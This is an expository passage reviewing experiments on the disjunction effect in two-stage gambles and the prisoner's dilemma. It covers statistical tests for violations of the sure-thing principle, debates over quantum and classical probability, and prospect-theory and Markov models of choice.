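Broekaert and colleagues suspected that the size of the payoffs, the order of the conditions and people's attitude to risk might explain the conflicting results, so they varied or measured all three. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and paid each 90 cents. Every gamble offered an even chance of winning an imaginary sum or losing half that amount. The stakes came in five sizes, from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200.

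In their first experiment, 94 attentive participants answered all three conditions at all five payoff sizes in random order and showed no disjunction effect at any size. Two other groups took part, one seeing only known results and the other only unknown ones. With the smallest payoffs, 87% accepted the second gamble when the first result was unknown, compared with 68% after a win and 71% after a loss. This difference was in the opposite direction to the original effect, and it was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing five payoff sizes.

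The second experiment tested the effect of order directly. Each participant faced ten gambles knowing the result of an earlier bet, five after a win and five after a loss, and five gambles without knowing the earlier result. The known and unknown blocks came in random order. Both blocks also included five single gambles with no earlier bet. Of the 1,119 people who gave complete answers, the main analysis included only the 822 who passed two hidden attention tests.

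When the known block came first, the unknown rate lay between the two known rates at every payoff size. When the unknown block came first, the unknown rate was higher than both known rates at every size, and the difference was highly significant. The full sample therefore showed no disjunction effect in either order, and a reversed effect when the unknown block came first.

The researchers then divided the participants by how many of the ten single gambles they had accepted. They called the 393 people who accepted all ten "less risk averse" and the other 429 "more risk averse". The order effect came mainly from the more risk-averse group. When these participants saw the unknown block first, their unknown rate was clearly above both known rates. When they saw it second, the rate was slightly below both. This small shortfall was just significant on a standard test (p = 0.045), but not on a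 version better suited to data with many ties (p = 0.062). The less risk-averse group showed no disjunction effect and only a weak, non-significant rise when the unknown block came first.

Broekaert and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants who start with the known block imagine a series of wins and losses, and the losses may weigh more heavily on cautious people, making them less willing to bet when the result is unknown. Those who start with the unknown block haven't yet imagined any losses.

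A simpler explanation is that people became less willing to gamble as the session went on. With payoffs of $200 and $100, each of the three acceptance rates was higher when its block came first. The rate was 60% in the first block and 58% in the second after a win, 73% and 65% after a loss, and 70% and 67% when the outcome was unknown. Such a decline lowers the rate in whichever condition comes second, so it raises the unknown rate relative to the known rates when the unknown block comes first and lowers it when that block comes second.

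The way the researchers formed the groups could also help to explain why the order mainly affected one of them. Everyone in the less risk-averse group had accepted all the single gambles in both blocks, so anyone who had become unwilling to take these gambles by the second block went into the more risk-averse group. The same five single gambles appeared in both blocks. If people also accepted fewer of them in the second block, the order effect would have little to do with knowing or not knowing a result.

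Comparing only the first blocks removes the problem. At the original payoffs, the rates are 60% after a win, 73% after a loss and 70% in the unknown condition, each based on about 400 people. The unknown rate lies between the other two, which is a serious difficulty for the reason-based explanation. Participants who started with the unknown block had not yet answered any questions about known results that could have made them aware of their preferences, so they should have shown the effect most clearly, but they did not show it at all at these payoffs.

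The participants also accepted the second gamble more often after a loss than after a win, whereas those in the 1992 study, the third Austrian experiment and Lambdin and Burdsal's experiment accepted more often after a win. Broekaert and colleagues describe their participants as conservative people who wanted to keep what they had won and recover what they had lost. If so, the "house money" reason had little influence on them. Few of them showed the violation individually. With the original payoffs, about 7% accepted after both a known win and a known loss but refused when the result was unknown, compared with 27% of the students in 1992.

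### Differences between cultures

Most of these experiments took place in the United States or Austria, and attitudes to gambling differ between countries. Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy (2017) therefore ran a similar experiment with 101 engineering students in Bengaluru, India, in *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence*. Each student called a coin toss, winning 100 rupees if they were right and losing 50 if they were wrong. The researchers told 70 students the result and did not tell the other 31. They then offered everyone a second toss at twice the stakes.

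Of the students who had won, 76% wanted to play again, compared with 58% of those who had lost and 55% of those who did not know whether they had won. The researchers attributed the difference from the 1992 results to culture. They also reported a strong disjunction effect among women, of whom 75% wanted to play again after a win, 53% after a loss and 41% when they did not know the outcome. They found no such effect among men, for whom the rates were 78%, 63% and 71%.

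The groups were too small for these conclusions. The percentages imply that 9 of 17 women accepted after a loss and 7 of 17 in the unknown condition, so the supposed effect among women is a difference of two people. The researchers also tested whether each rate differed from 50%, but they should have tested whether the rates differed from one another. They had no Western comparison group of their own, and the doubled stakes could also have changed the results. The experiment shows that the original rate of 36% in the unknown condition does not occur everywhere, but replications in the West show this too.

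*Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* (2019) proposes almost the opposite, that the phase is nearly the same across national, linguistic and cultural backgrounds in similar decisions. The phase is a quantity in quantum models that governs how far the unknown rate departs from the classical average. Acceptance rates could still differ between countries, because they also depend on how people respond to known wins and losses. But the results from Broekaert and colleagues fit poorly with this hypothesis, since the unknown rate was 9 points above the average in one order and about equal to it in the other, among people from a single country.

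### What a new experimenter has to decide

If the aim is only to compare group rates, it is best to give each question to a separate group, because then no answer can influence another. If the aim is to find individual violations, every participant has to answer all three questions, and the experimenter has to limit how much one answer influences the next. Leaving a week or more between questions, as Tversky and Shafir did, helps people forget their earlier answers, but some participants will probably drop out. The order of the questions should vary at random between participants. The experimenter can then analyse everyone's first answer separately, which also provides a between-subjects experiment.

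The payoffs should be neither so small that almost everyone accepts nor so large that almost everyone refuses. In Broekaert and colleagues' second experiment, the more risk-averse participants most often accepted in all three conditions when the payoffs were smallest, and refused in all three when they were largest. People who always give the same answer add nothing to the difference between conditions. It also helps if the acceptance rates after a known win and a known loss are close together. With rates of 80% and 37%, as in the third Austrian experiment, the rate when the outcome is unknown can be more than 20 points below their average and still lie between them. A small pilot can show which payoffs avoid these problems.

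The evidence gives little reason to spend much on real stakes. Kuhberger and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between real and imagined money. Broekaert and colleagues also cite a 1999 review of financial incentives by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, which found no replicated case in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes, behaving as a well-specified alternative predicted, but followed the rational theory at high stakes. An experimenter would still need real stakes to claim that the effect matters for actual gambling.

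The unknown condition needs careful wording. Besides joining the two possible results with "or", Broekaert and colleagues stated both amounts and added that participants would learn the result after making their next decision. They labelled the button for refusing a gamble "stop playing", which could suggest leaving the experiment. They think participants understood that it applied only to the current gamble, because everyone had practised with three gambles first and every two-stage question began with the statement that the participant had just played a new game. More explicit wording may also prompt people to think through both results, which Tversky and Shafir believed they fail to do. The best way to find out whether it does is to assign participants at random to one of two wordings.

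Online experiments need attention checks. Broekaert and colleagues hid theirs in what looked like an ordinary gamble by adding a sentence that told participants which button to press. In the second experiment, about 27% of the people who gave complete answers failed at least one of the two checks. Their acceptance rates did not change with the size of the payoffs, which suggests they barely read the questions. The researchers also randomly switched the positions of the two buttons, so anyone who kept clicking in the same place would accept the gamble about half the time.

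However, excluding people can make the groups less comparable. In the first experiment, the check removed 30% of the people who saw known results (50 of 168) but only 15% of those who saw unknown ones (20 of 134). Random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable after such uneven losses, which is another reason to be cautious about the 87% acceptance rate in that comparison. Placing the check before participants see any of the three conditions would avoid the problem.

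Researchers studying attitudes to risk should measure them in a separate session, or at least before the main task, and set the cutoff between groups in advance. Otherwise the measure can reflect the same within-session changes it is supposed to explain.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that the experimenter wants to detect. For an acceptance rate p and a desired standard error SE, the required number is

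N = p(1 − p) / SE²

Broekaert and colleagues expected differences of about 10 percentage points. They took p as 0.5, the value that requires the most people, and SE as 0.025, which gives 0.25 / 0.000625 = 400 people for each order. They allowed for about a third to fail the attention tests, so they aimed for 600 people in each order, or 1,200 in all.

With two separate groups of 400 people each, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 3.5 points, so a true difference of 10 points will usually be significant. With 71 people per group, as in 1992, the standard error is about 8.4 points. That sample was large enough to detect the original gap of 19 points between the rates after a loss and in the unknown condition, but an experiment of that size would miss a true gap of 10 points more than three times out of four. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as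 many people, so a gap of 5 points requires about 1,600 in each group.

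## Deciding whether the data break the sure-thing principle

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from low choice rates in the unknown condition: that a group shows a disjunction effect, that individuals violate the sure-thing principle, and that human choice breaches the law of total probability. A disjunction effect can be identified from a group's choice rates in the three conditions, but identifying an individual violation requires one person's answers in all three. A breach of the law would require probabilities that all belong to one distribution, and it is doubtful that either task provides them.

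Tversky and Shafir concluded from the majority's choices in each condition that individual students violated the sure-thing principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens use an imaginary population to show why this conclusion does not follow.

### A disjunction effect without any violation

| | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of the people** | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| **The other half** | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
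| **Acceptance rate** | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody in this population breaks the principle, because nobody makes the same choice after a win and after a loss. Yet the rate when the outcome is unknown is 50 percentage points below the rates after a win and after a loss, a larger disjunction effect than in any of the experiments described so far.

These people can also be ordinary decision makers. Suppose that, for one of them, accepting the second gamble is worth 1 point more than refusing it after a win and 3 points less after a loss. If this person gives the two results equal weight, accepting is worth 1 point less than refusing on average, so they refuse when they don't know the result. Swapping the two numbers gives a member of the other half.

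Lambdin and Burdsal pointed out in 2007 that a disjunction effect in a group does not imply that individuals violate the sure-thing principle. Individuals can also violate the principle without producing a group effect. Suppose half of a population accepts the second gamble after either known result but refuses it when the result is unknown, and the other half does the opposite. Everyone violates the principle, but all three acceptance rates are 50%, so the group shows no disjunction effect.

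### Telling people a result is not conditioning on it

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also reject the claim that a disjunction effect violates the law of total probability. They argue that conditioning on a win, as in P(G | W), the probability of accepting given a win, means looking only at the people who won, without changing anything about their situation. Telling people that they won changes what they know, which may change their choices.

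Suppose that everyone in an imaginary population plays the first bet and half of them win. If the experimenter tells nobody the result, nobody accepts the second bet. The acceptance rate is then zero among winners, among losers and overall, so the law of total probability holds, since 0 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0. If the experimenter instead tells everyone their result, half of the winners and half of the losers accept. The overall rate is then one half, and the law still holds, since ½ = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½.

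Gelastopoulos and Le Mens write Pu for probabilities when the result is unrevealed and Pr for probabilities when it is revealed. The supposed breach appears only in an equation that mixes the two:

Pu(G) = P(W) × Pr(G | W) + P(L) × Pr(G | L)

For the imaginary population, this equation gives 0 = ½. The law of total probability applies to a single distribution, but this equation combines two, Pu and Pr. The equation would follow from the law if Pu(G) and Pr(G) were equal, meaning that telling people their results did not change the overall acceptance rate. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens know of no argument for that equality, and people may have good reasons to choose differently once they know more.

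The same reasoning applies to the double-slit experiment, which inspired much of the quantum work. A source fires particles at a barrier with two slits, and a small detector behind it counts arrivals. The chance that a particle reaches the detector with both slits open is not the sum of the chances with only the left or only the right slit open. Dzhafarov and Kon, in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, argue that the three chances come from three different physical arrangements, so classical probability does not require the first to equal the sum of the other two. They regard probability theory as an abstract framework, like logic, that makes no empirical predictions of its own and therefore cannot be contradicted by observation.

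*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) describes the sure-thing principle as a psychological version of the law of total probability. Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, conclude that people who violate the principle do not follow classical probability. The population in which everyone violates the principle is a counterexample, because its rates are all 50% whether or not its members know the result, so the law holds.

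### What the other side can reply

Little dispute remains about the strictly mathematical point. Dzhafarov and Kon report that Jerome Busemeyer, a leading quantum modeller, told them in April 2018 that when he and his colleagues say the law is violated, they mean only that an event's probability can depend on which other events an experimenter records with it, not that the formula fails.

The prediction that the unknown rate lies between the known rates can still test a "two state" model, as Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in their 2006 paper. In this model, uninformed players guess the other's move and then act as informed players would. A disjunction effect counts against the model. It does not rule out classical decision theory as a whole, which also allows players to weigh both possibilities, as the people with values of 1 and −3 above do.

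In a published response to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, Nasu and Maruyama distinguish two meanings of "the opponent defects." The first is an event in the world, the opponent's actual move. They agree that the data cannot conflict with the law under this reading, but add that the law then becomes uninformative. An uninformed player's choice does not depend on the actual move, so all the probabilities of defecting in the formula are equal, whatever the experiment finds.

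The phrase can also refer to an event in the participant's mind, the expectation that the opponent will defect. The law then applies to how people decide, and Nasu and Maruyama think this reading is more useful. They attribute the law's conflict with the data to the assumption that every uninformed player is certain which move the opponent will make, and their own classical model uses graded expectations instead. Their response therefore defends using the law to model decisions, but it gives no new support to the claim that people violate it.

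The quantum modellers have said little about the argument. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu still list the disjunction effect among the findings a model should explain. They do not cite Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, whose preprint appeared only months before their paper.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens limit their argument to experiments that reveal a result, and exclude those, like Croson's, that ask people to guess it. Dzhafarov and Kon's version covers both kinds. Asking for a guess also changes the conditions under which people choose, so the rates with and without a guess belong to different distributions.

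### A test for group rates

Researchers can sometimes prove from group choice rates that some people violate the sure-thing principle, even when each person answers only one question. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a test for this by calculating how many people must make the same choice in both known conditions.

Suppose that 90% of people would accept the second gamble after a win and 80% would accept it after a loss. Then 10% would refuse after a win and 20% after a loss, so at most 30% would refuse in either case and at least 70% would accept in both. The principle requires those people to accept when the outcome is unknown. If fewer than 70% do, somebody must be violating it.

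In general, let x_W, x_L and x_U be the acceptance rates after a win, after a loss and in the unknown condition. At least x_W + x_L − 1 of the people accept in both known conditions, which sets a lower limit on the unknown rate. There is an upper limit too. At most x_W + x_L accept in at least one known condition, and everyone else refuses in both, so the principle requires them to refuse in the unknown condition. If everyone follows the principle, then

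x_W + x_L − 1 ≤ x_U ≤ x_W + x_L

The upper limit never matters in the experiments covered here, because the two known rates always add up to more than 100%.

The acceptance rates for the original gamble pass the test. In the within-subjects version, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28, and the unknown rate was 0.36. In the between-subjects version, the limit is 0.26 and the rate was 0.38. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also prove that when rates pass, nobody can infer a violation from the rates alone, because some population of people who follow the principle could have produced them. In one such population for the within-subjects rates, 28% accept in both known conditions, 41% only after a win and 31% only after a loss. If the 28% also accept in the unknown condition, along with another 8% of the population from the other two groups, the rates are 69% after a win, 59% after a loss and 36%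 when the outcome is unknown.

The later gamble experiments also pass this test. Their highest lower limit is 34%, for the students in Bengaluru, and the rate in the unknown condition is above 34% in every experiment.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens applied their test only to the two-stage gamble. The table shows that the test gives a different result for the prisoner's dilemma, based on the defection rates given earlier.

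| Prisoner's dilemma experiment | Lower limit | Unknown rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 81% | 63% | 18 below |
| Li and Taplin, 2002, average of seven games | 59% | 72% | 13 above |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 75% | 66% | 9 below |
| Hristova and Grinberg, 2008 | 90% | 88% | 2 below |
| Hristova and Grinberg, 2010, awkward payoffs | 77% | 73% | 4 below |
| The same, round payoffs | 78% | 80% | 2 above |
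| Moves settled in advance, awkward payoffs | 81% | 79% | 2 below |
| Moves settled in advance, round payoffs | 74% | 86% | 12 above |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | 50% | 64% | 14 above |

The original experiment and its closest copy clearly fail the test, by 18 and 9 percentage points. The size of each failure is also the minimum share of violations, so these figures match the minimums calculated earlier from the cooperation rates. Li and Taplin's data pass whichever published version is right, since the rates of 83% and 66% give a lower limit of 49%, and the third rate, 60%, is above it.

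The two tasks differ because the test depends heavily on how close the known rates are to 100%. The data break the principle only if the unknown rate falls below the lower known rate by more than the share of people who make the opposite choice in the other known condition. Only 3% of Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, so a drop of more than 3 points was enough. In the gamble, 31% refused after a win, so the unknown rate needed to fall more than 31 points below the 59% who accepted after a loss. An experimenter who wants to prove violations with separate groups should therefore choose payoffs that make almost everyone act the same way in both known conditions.

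### Sampling error and repeated games

The test is exact for a whole population, but experimenters have only samples. If the three rates come from separate groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between the lower limit and the unknown rate is

√{[x_W(1 − x_W) + x_L(1 − x_L) + x_U(1 − x_U)] / n}

With Shafir and Tversky's rates, the standard error is about 0.63/√n, where n is the number of people in each group. An 18-point failure would exceed two standard errors with as few as 50 people in each group, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But the failures in Hristova and Grinberg's 2010 experiments were 4 points and 2 points, in samples of 33 and 27 people, and differences of that size easily arise by chance.

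The standard error is harder to estimate for the 2006 experiment because each person contributed six triads, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If all 528 triads were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Busemeyer and colleagues report t-tests of the differences between conditions, treating each person as a single observation. The standard error calculated from those tests is roughly 3.5 points, assuming people's choices cluster to a similar degree in every condition. The 9-point failure is then about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence.

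Pooling several games makes the test more lenient. If the rates for every payoff table satisfy the inequality, their averages do too, so a failure in the averages means that at least one table fails. But the averages can pass even when one table fails, because the other tables can offset the violation. Li and Taplin's average over seven games therefore doesn't show whether one of those games would fail.

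Pooling also hides which people violated the principle. A minimum of 9% of the triads in the 2006 data is about 48 triads, which could all have come from eight people who violated the principle with all six payoff tables.

A failure also proves a violation only if preferences stay the same between questions. The order of conditions was fixed in 2006, so a player who became more willing to defect during the session could cooperate in the unknown condition and defect in both known ones without ever holding preferences that break the principle. Using separate groups avoids this problem, but the groups must be comparable.

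### The eight response patterns

When the same people answer all three questions, the experimenter can count violations directly. Broekaert and colleagues list how often each pattern of answers occurred among the 98 students in the original gamble, and the table converts those shares into numbers of students. The last column gives the numbers expected if every student had the same probabilities of accepting (69% after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% in the unknown condition) and each answer was independent of the others.

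| After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Students | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | 14 | 14.4 |
| **Accept** | **Accept** | **Refuse** | **26** | **25.9** |
| Accept | Refuse | Accept | 11 | 9.9 |
| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 17 | 17.8 |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | 6 | 6.3 |
| Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 12 | 11.4 |
| **Refuse** | **Refuse** | **Accept** | **4** | **4.4** |
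| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 8 | 7.9 |

The bold rows show the 30 of 98 students whose own choices violated the sure-thing principle. The group rates alone could not prove that there were any such students. Without them, the acceptance rates would be 62% after a win, 47% after a loss and 46% in the unknown condition, so the disjunction effect would almost disappear. The effect in 1992 therefore did not come from a mixture of rule-followers like the one that Gelastopoulos and Le Mens imagined, although such a mixture is possible in principle.

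The last column suggests a different explanation, that each student's answers were independent of one another. If they were, the expected number of violators would be 30.2. No pattern's observed count differs from its expected count by much more than one person. For the pattern that Tversky and Shafir emphasised (accept, accept, refuse), the expected share is 0.26 and the observed share is 0.27. Students who accepted after a win were no more likely than the others to accept after a loss (40 of 68, or 59%, compared with 18 of 30, or 60%).

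### If choices are partly random

Because the match is so close, the 1992 patterns add almost no information to the three group rates. The 30 "violators" may have had settled preferences that broke the principle. Or all the students may have had much the same tendencies and might have given different patterns on another day, in which case the 30 differed from their classmates only by chance.

Random choice produces violations even when the missing information has no effect. If everyone accepted with a probability of 60% in every condition, independently each time, 24% of people would show one of the two violating patterns. A count of violators therefore proves little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. Random choice can account for the violators in the 1992 data, but a theory still has to explain why acceptance fell to 36% in the unknown condition, which made the pattern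 "accept, accept, refuse" much more common than its opposite.

Lambdin and Burdsal disagree with Broekaert and colleagues about how to decide whether the data break the sure-thing principle. Lambdin and Burdsal would look only at the 40 students in the 1992 study who accepted the second gamble after both a win and a loss. Of these, 26 (65%) refused it in the unknown condition. The same calculation gives about 43% in their own coin-toss experiment, 23% in the third Austrian experiment and 17 to 18% in Broekaert and colleagues' second experiment. By this measure, violations have become much rarer since the original study.

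Broekaert and colleagues object that this treats each answer as a fixed response, when it is one random outcome of an underlying tendency to gamble. Someone with a 60% chance of accepting will sometimes refuse, so a single refusal does not show a considered preference. The 1992 data fit their objection well. In the unknown condition, 64% of all 98 students refused, compared with 65% of the 40 students whom Lambdin and Burdsal would single out, so selecting those students barely changes the refusal rate.

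But in the later experiments, people who accepted one gamble were more likely to accept the others, so their choices do not seem independent. In Lambdin and Burdsal's experiment, 62% of all participants refused in the unknown condition, compared with 43% of those who had accepted in both known conditions. If the choices had been independent, about 26% of participants would have produced violations, but only 18% did. In Broekaert and colleagues' second experiment, independence predicts violations by about 22% of participants in either order, but the actual figures were 11% when the known block came first and 14% when it came second.

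There are at least two possible reasons for this. People may differ in how much they like gambling, which would make each person's answers resemble each other. They may also remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Participants in the later experiments answered everything in one session, while the 1992 students had a week or more between questions. Memory would explain why only the later answers were related, but not why a lasting taste for gambling didn't make the 1992 answers related too.

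Broekaert and colleagues looked for violations of the principle by checking whether "accept, accept, refuse" was the dominant pattern, and found that it was not. This check has the same weakness that they criticise in Lambdin and Burdsal's approach. The pattern was the most common in the 1992 data, but it would also have been the most common if each person's three answers had been independent of each other, with the same group acceptance rates.

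If choices are partly random, they reveal preferences only imperfectly, so the sure-thing principle, which concerns preferences, needs restating. A natural version is that someone who is more likely than not to choose an action under each known outcome should also be more likely than not to choose it when the outcome is unknown. This reverses the verdict on the two original experiments. If every player in the prisoner's dilemma had defected with the group's probabilities of 97%, 84% and 63%, each would have been more likely than not to defect in all three conditions, and nobody would have broken the restated principle. If every student in the gamble had accepted with the group's probabilities of 69%, 59% and 36%, each would have been more likely than not to accept after either known result but to refuse in the unknown condition, so everyone would have broken it.

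The test for group rates gave the opposite answers because it assumes that each person has one fixed answer to each question. Neither that assumption nor the assumption that choices are independent is likely to be entirely true. In the original prisoner's dilemma, about 30% of triads would be violations if people chose independently at the group rates. If their answers were fixed, the same rates would imply at least 18%. The reported figure is 25%.

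An experimenter can find out how random the answers are by asking each question twice, some time apart. If every student accepted after a win with a probability of 69%, independently each time, they would give the same answer twice only 57% of the time, whereas students with fixed preferences would almost always do so. Without repeating the questions, neither the group rates nor the eight patterns can show how many people hold preferences that break the principle.

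### When the principle applies at all

Even a person with fixed preferences may have a good reason to make the opposite choice in the unknown condition. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed this by changing Savage's story about the businessman, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). In Jeffrey's version, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would improve the Democratic candidate's chances. If the businessman thinks this candidate would be a disaster for the city, buying could be a good deal after either result but a terrible one before the election, because it would help the candidate win.

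Jeffrey proposed to apply the principle only when the event is independent of the action. Pearl considers this too strict and excludes only cases in which the action causes a change in the chances of the event. He writes the condition as

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

where f and g are the two actions, B is the event, and "do" means that someone carries out the action rather than merely being observed to have done so. The distinction matters because observing an action can reveal something about a person. Smokers may have a higher success rate than non-smokers among men and also among women, but a lower one overall, if most smokers belong to the less successful sex. Learning that someone smokes is then bad news about their chances, although nothing suggests that smoking harms them. For this reason, Pearl argues, the principle does not follow from probability theory, which has no way of expressing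 the difference between causing and observing.

Pearl's condition affects how to interpret quasi-magical thinking in the prisoner's dilemma. In the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, a player might think that the other has a 50% chance of cooperating if the player defects. Defecting is then worth 57.5 on average, and cooperating is worth more if the player believes that it would raise that chance above 65%. Someone who really believed this could defect in both known conditions and cooperate in the unknown one without breaking Pearl's version of the principle, although their belief about cause and effect would be mistaken.

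A player might instead think only that the other person reasons in a similar way, so that their choices will probably match. The player's own choice is then evidence about the other's move but does not influence it. Pearl's condition holds, and the principle still implies defection. Under Jeffrey's stricter condition, the principle would not apply to this player. Researchers who count violations in the prisoner's dilemma therefore need to ask how players think the two moves are connected. In the gamble, accepting the second bet cannot change the result of the first, so no such connection could justify the choices of the 30 students in 1992.

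## Making predictions with classical models

A classical model uses ordinary probability theory, but the modeller still has to decide how people value the payoffs, what uninformed people believe, and how those beliefs lead to a choice. Tversky and Shafir proposed the first such model for the gamble in 1992, using prospect theory.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they have now. A value function converts each gain or loss into subjective value. As Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe it, the function flattens out in both directions and is steeper for losses. A second $100 therefore matters less than the first, whether people win it or lose it, and losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. A common version is

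v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

where the exponent 0.88 produces the flattening and 2.25 is the extra weight on losses.

In Tversky and Shafir's account, people who know the first result add it to the possible results of the second bet. A winner who accepts ends up with $400 or $100, and one who refuses keeps $200. A loser who accepts ends up $100 ahead or $200 behind, and one who refuses stays $100 behind. People who don't know the result have conflicting reasons to accept and fail to work out their current position, so they treat it as zero and value the second bet by itself.

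| Condition | Results if they accept | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After a win** | +$400 or +$100 | (194.9 + 57.5) / 2 = 126.2 | 105.9 | 20.3 |
| **After a loss** | +$100 or −$200 | (57.5 − 238.3) / 2 = −90.4 | −129.5 | 39.1 |
| **Unknown** | +$200 or −$100 | (105.9 − 129.5) / 2 = −11.8 | 0 | −11.8 |

This person accepts after a win, accepts after a loss and refuses when the result is unknown. The refusal comes entirely from the change of reference point. Someone who gave equal weight to both possible positions would find accepting better by (20.3 + 39.1) / 2 = 29.7.

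The refusal also requires a strong dislike of losses. Since the possible gain is twice the possible loss, the weight on losses must exceed 2^0.88, or about 1.84. With a lower weight, the person accepts in all three conditions. Tversky and Shafir's own function had no separate weight on losses. According to Broekaert and colleagues, it used one exponent for gains and a larger one for losses, both below 1. Exponents of 0.65 and 0.75, for example, give the same three choices, but the uninformed person refuses by a tiny margin, because accepting has a value of −0.2 and refusing has a value of 0.

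So far the theory gives only a yes or a no. To predict an acceptance rate, a modeller needs a rule that turns differences in value into probabilities. A common choice is the logistic function,

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × difference))

where s sets how sensitive people are to the difference. With the values in the table and s = 0.04, the predicted rates are 69% after a win, 83% after a loss and 38% in the unknown condition. The original within-subjects rates were 69%, 59% and 36%. Two of the predictions are very close, but the one for losers is 24 points too high. Changing s doesn't solve this, because the difference in value is about twice as large after a loss as after a win. Broekaert and colleagues point out that prospect theory predicts more acceptance after a loss than after a win, which their own participants showed but the original ones did not.

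Their main objection is that the theory wrongly predicts how larger payoffs affect choices in the known conditions. With a power function, doubling every payoff multiplies every value by the same factor, here 1.84, so the theory predicts more acceptance in both known conditions. With s = 0.04, the predicted acceptance rate after a win rises from 56% for the smallest gamble in their experiment (win $50 or lose $25) to 82% for the largest (win $400 or lose $200). The actual rates fell as the payoffs grew. Broekaert and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential value functions, but neither removed the conflict. The theory does better in the unknown condition, where it can predict a fall.

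They also object that participants who saw the unknown block first accepted more often when the result was unknown than with either known result. The account predicts that they would accept less often, and it cannot represent the order of the blocks. Even before seeing any known results, 70% of these participants accepted the original payoffs, although accepting has a negative value under the account. If most of them gave losses a weight below 1.84, that would explain the missing disjunction effect, but not why acceptance fell with larger payoffs.

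### A Markov model of beliefs and actions

A Markov model describes how a decision develops over time, whereas prospect theory compares the options once. The model consists of a set of states and the rates at which a person moves between them, and these moves depend only on the current state. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) presents a Markov model for both tasks as a classical counterpart to its quantum model.

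For the prisoner's dilemma, each state combines a belief about the other player's move with an intended action. The four states are DD, DC, CD and CC, where DC, for example, means that the person believes the other player will defect and intends to cooperate. An uninformed person starts with a probability of ¼ for each state. Learning that the other player defected leaves only DD and DC, with a probability of ½ each, and learning that the other player cooperated leaves only CD and CC, also with a probability of ½ each. For the gamble, the beliefs are "won" and "lost" and the actions are "play" and "don't play".

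A rate matrix then describes how intentions change. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| | From DD | From DC | From CD | From CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To DD** | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **To DC** | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **To CD** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| **To CC** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

Each positive number is the rate of moving from the state at the top of its column to the state at the left of its row. In 0.01 units of time, about 4% of the probability in DC moves to DD, and about 1% of the probability in DD moves to DC. Each negative number is the total rate of leaving a state, so every column adds up to zero and the total probability stays the same.

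If φ is the list of four probabilities and K is the matrix, the process follows

dφ/dt = Kφ, which gives φ(t) = e^(tK) φ(0)

For someone who knows the other player's move, the probability of intending to defect after time t is

P(defect) = k/(1 + k) + [½ − k/(1 + k)] × e^(−(1 + k)t)

where k is the rate of switching from cooperation to defection. With k = 4, this probability is 50% at the start, 69% at t = 0.2 and eventually 80%. With k = 1.5, it eventually reaches 60%.

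Pothos and Busemeyer let k increase with the payoff advantage of defecting. In their sample game, defecting earns 5 more whatever the other player does. If people care only about their own payoffs, k is therefore the same whether a player believes the other will defect or cooperate, and the model predicts equal defection rates in the two conditions where the player knows the other's move.

They also added a second matrix for cognitive dissonance, the tendency to bring beliefs and actions into line. It shifts people who intend to cooperate towards believing that the other player will too, and people who intend to defect towards believing that the other player will defect. If this matrix is used alone and strongly favours agreement between beliefs and actions, the model ends with about 45% in each of DD and CC and about 5% in each of DC and CD.

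### Why the model predicts an average

The starting point of an uninformed person is an equal mixture of the two informed starting points:

(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) = ½ × (½, ½, 0, 0) + ½ × (0, 0, ½, ½)

Multiplying by e^(tK) preserves this mixture, because applying a matrix to the average of two distributions gives the average of the two results. The unknown rate is therefore halfway between the known rates at every moment. With the invented rates above, it eventually reaches (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%. If uninformed people initially believe that the other player will defect with probability p, the weights become p and 1 − p, but the result is still a weighted average. Adding cognitive dissonance doesn't change this as long as the same combined matrix applies in all three conditions.

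Pothos and Busemeyer also considered a version in which cognitive dissonance affects only uninformed people. They argue that dissonance still doesn't affect the defection rate, because the second matrix changes beliefs but not intended actions. This is true only if k is the same for both beliefs, because otherwise a change in belief also changes how fast a person switches actions. With the invented rates and a dissonance matrix that moves beliefs towards agreement ten times as fast as away from it, uninformed people's defection rate eventually reaches 66% instead of 70%. Their conclusion still holds, because the overall switching rate of uninformed people always lies between 1.5 and 4, which keeps their defection rate between the two known rates.

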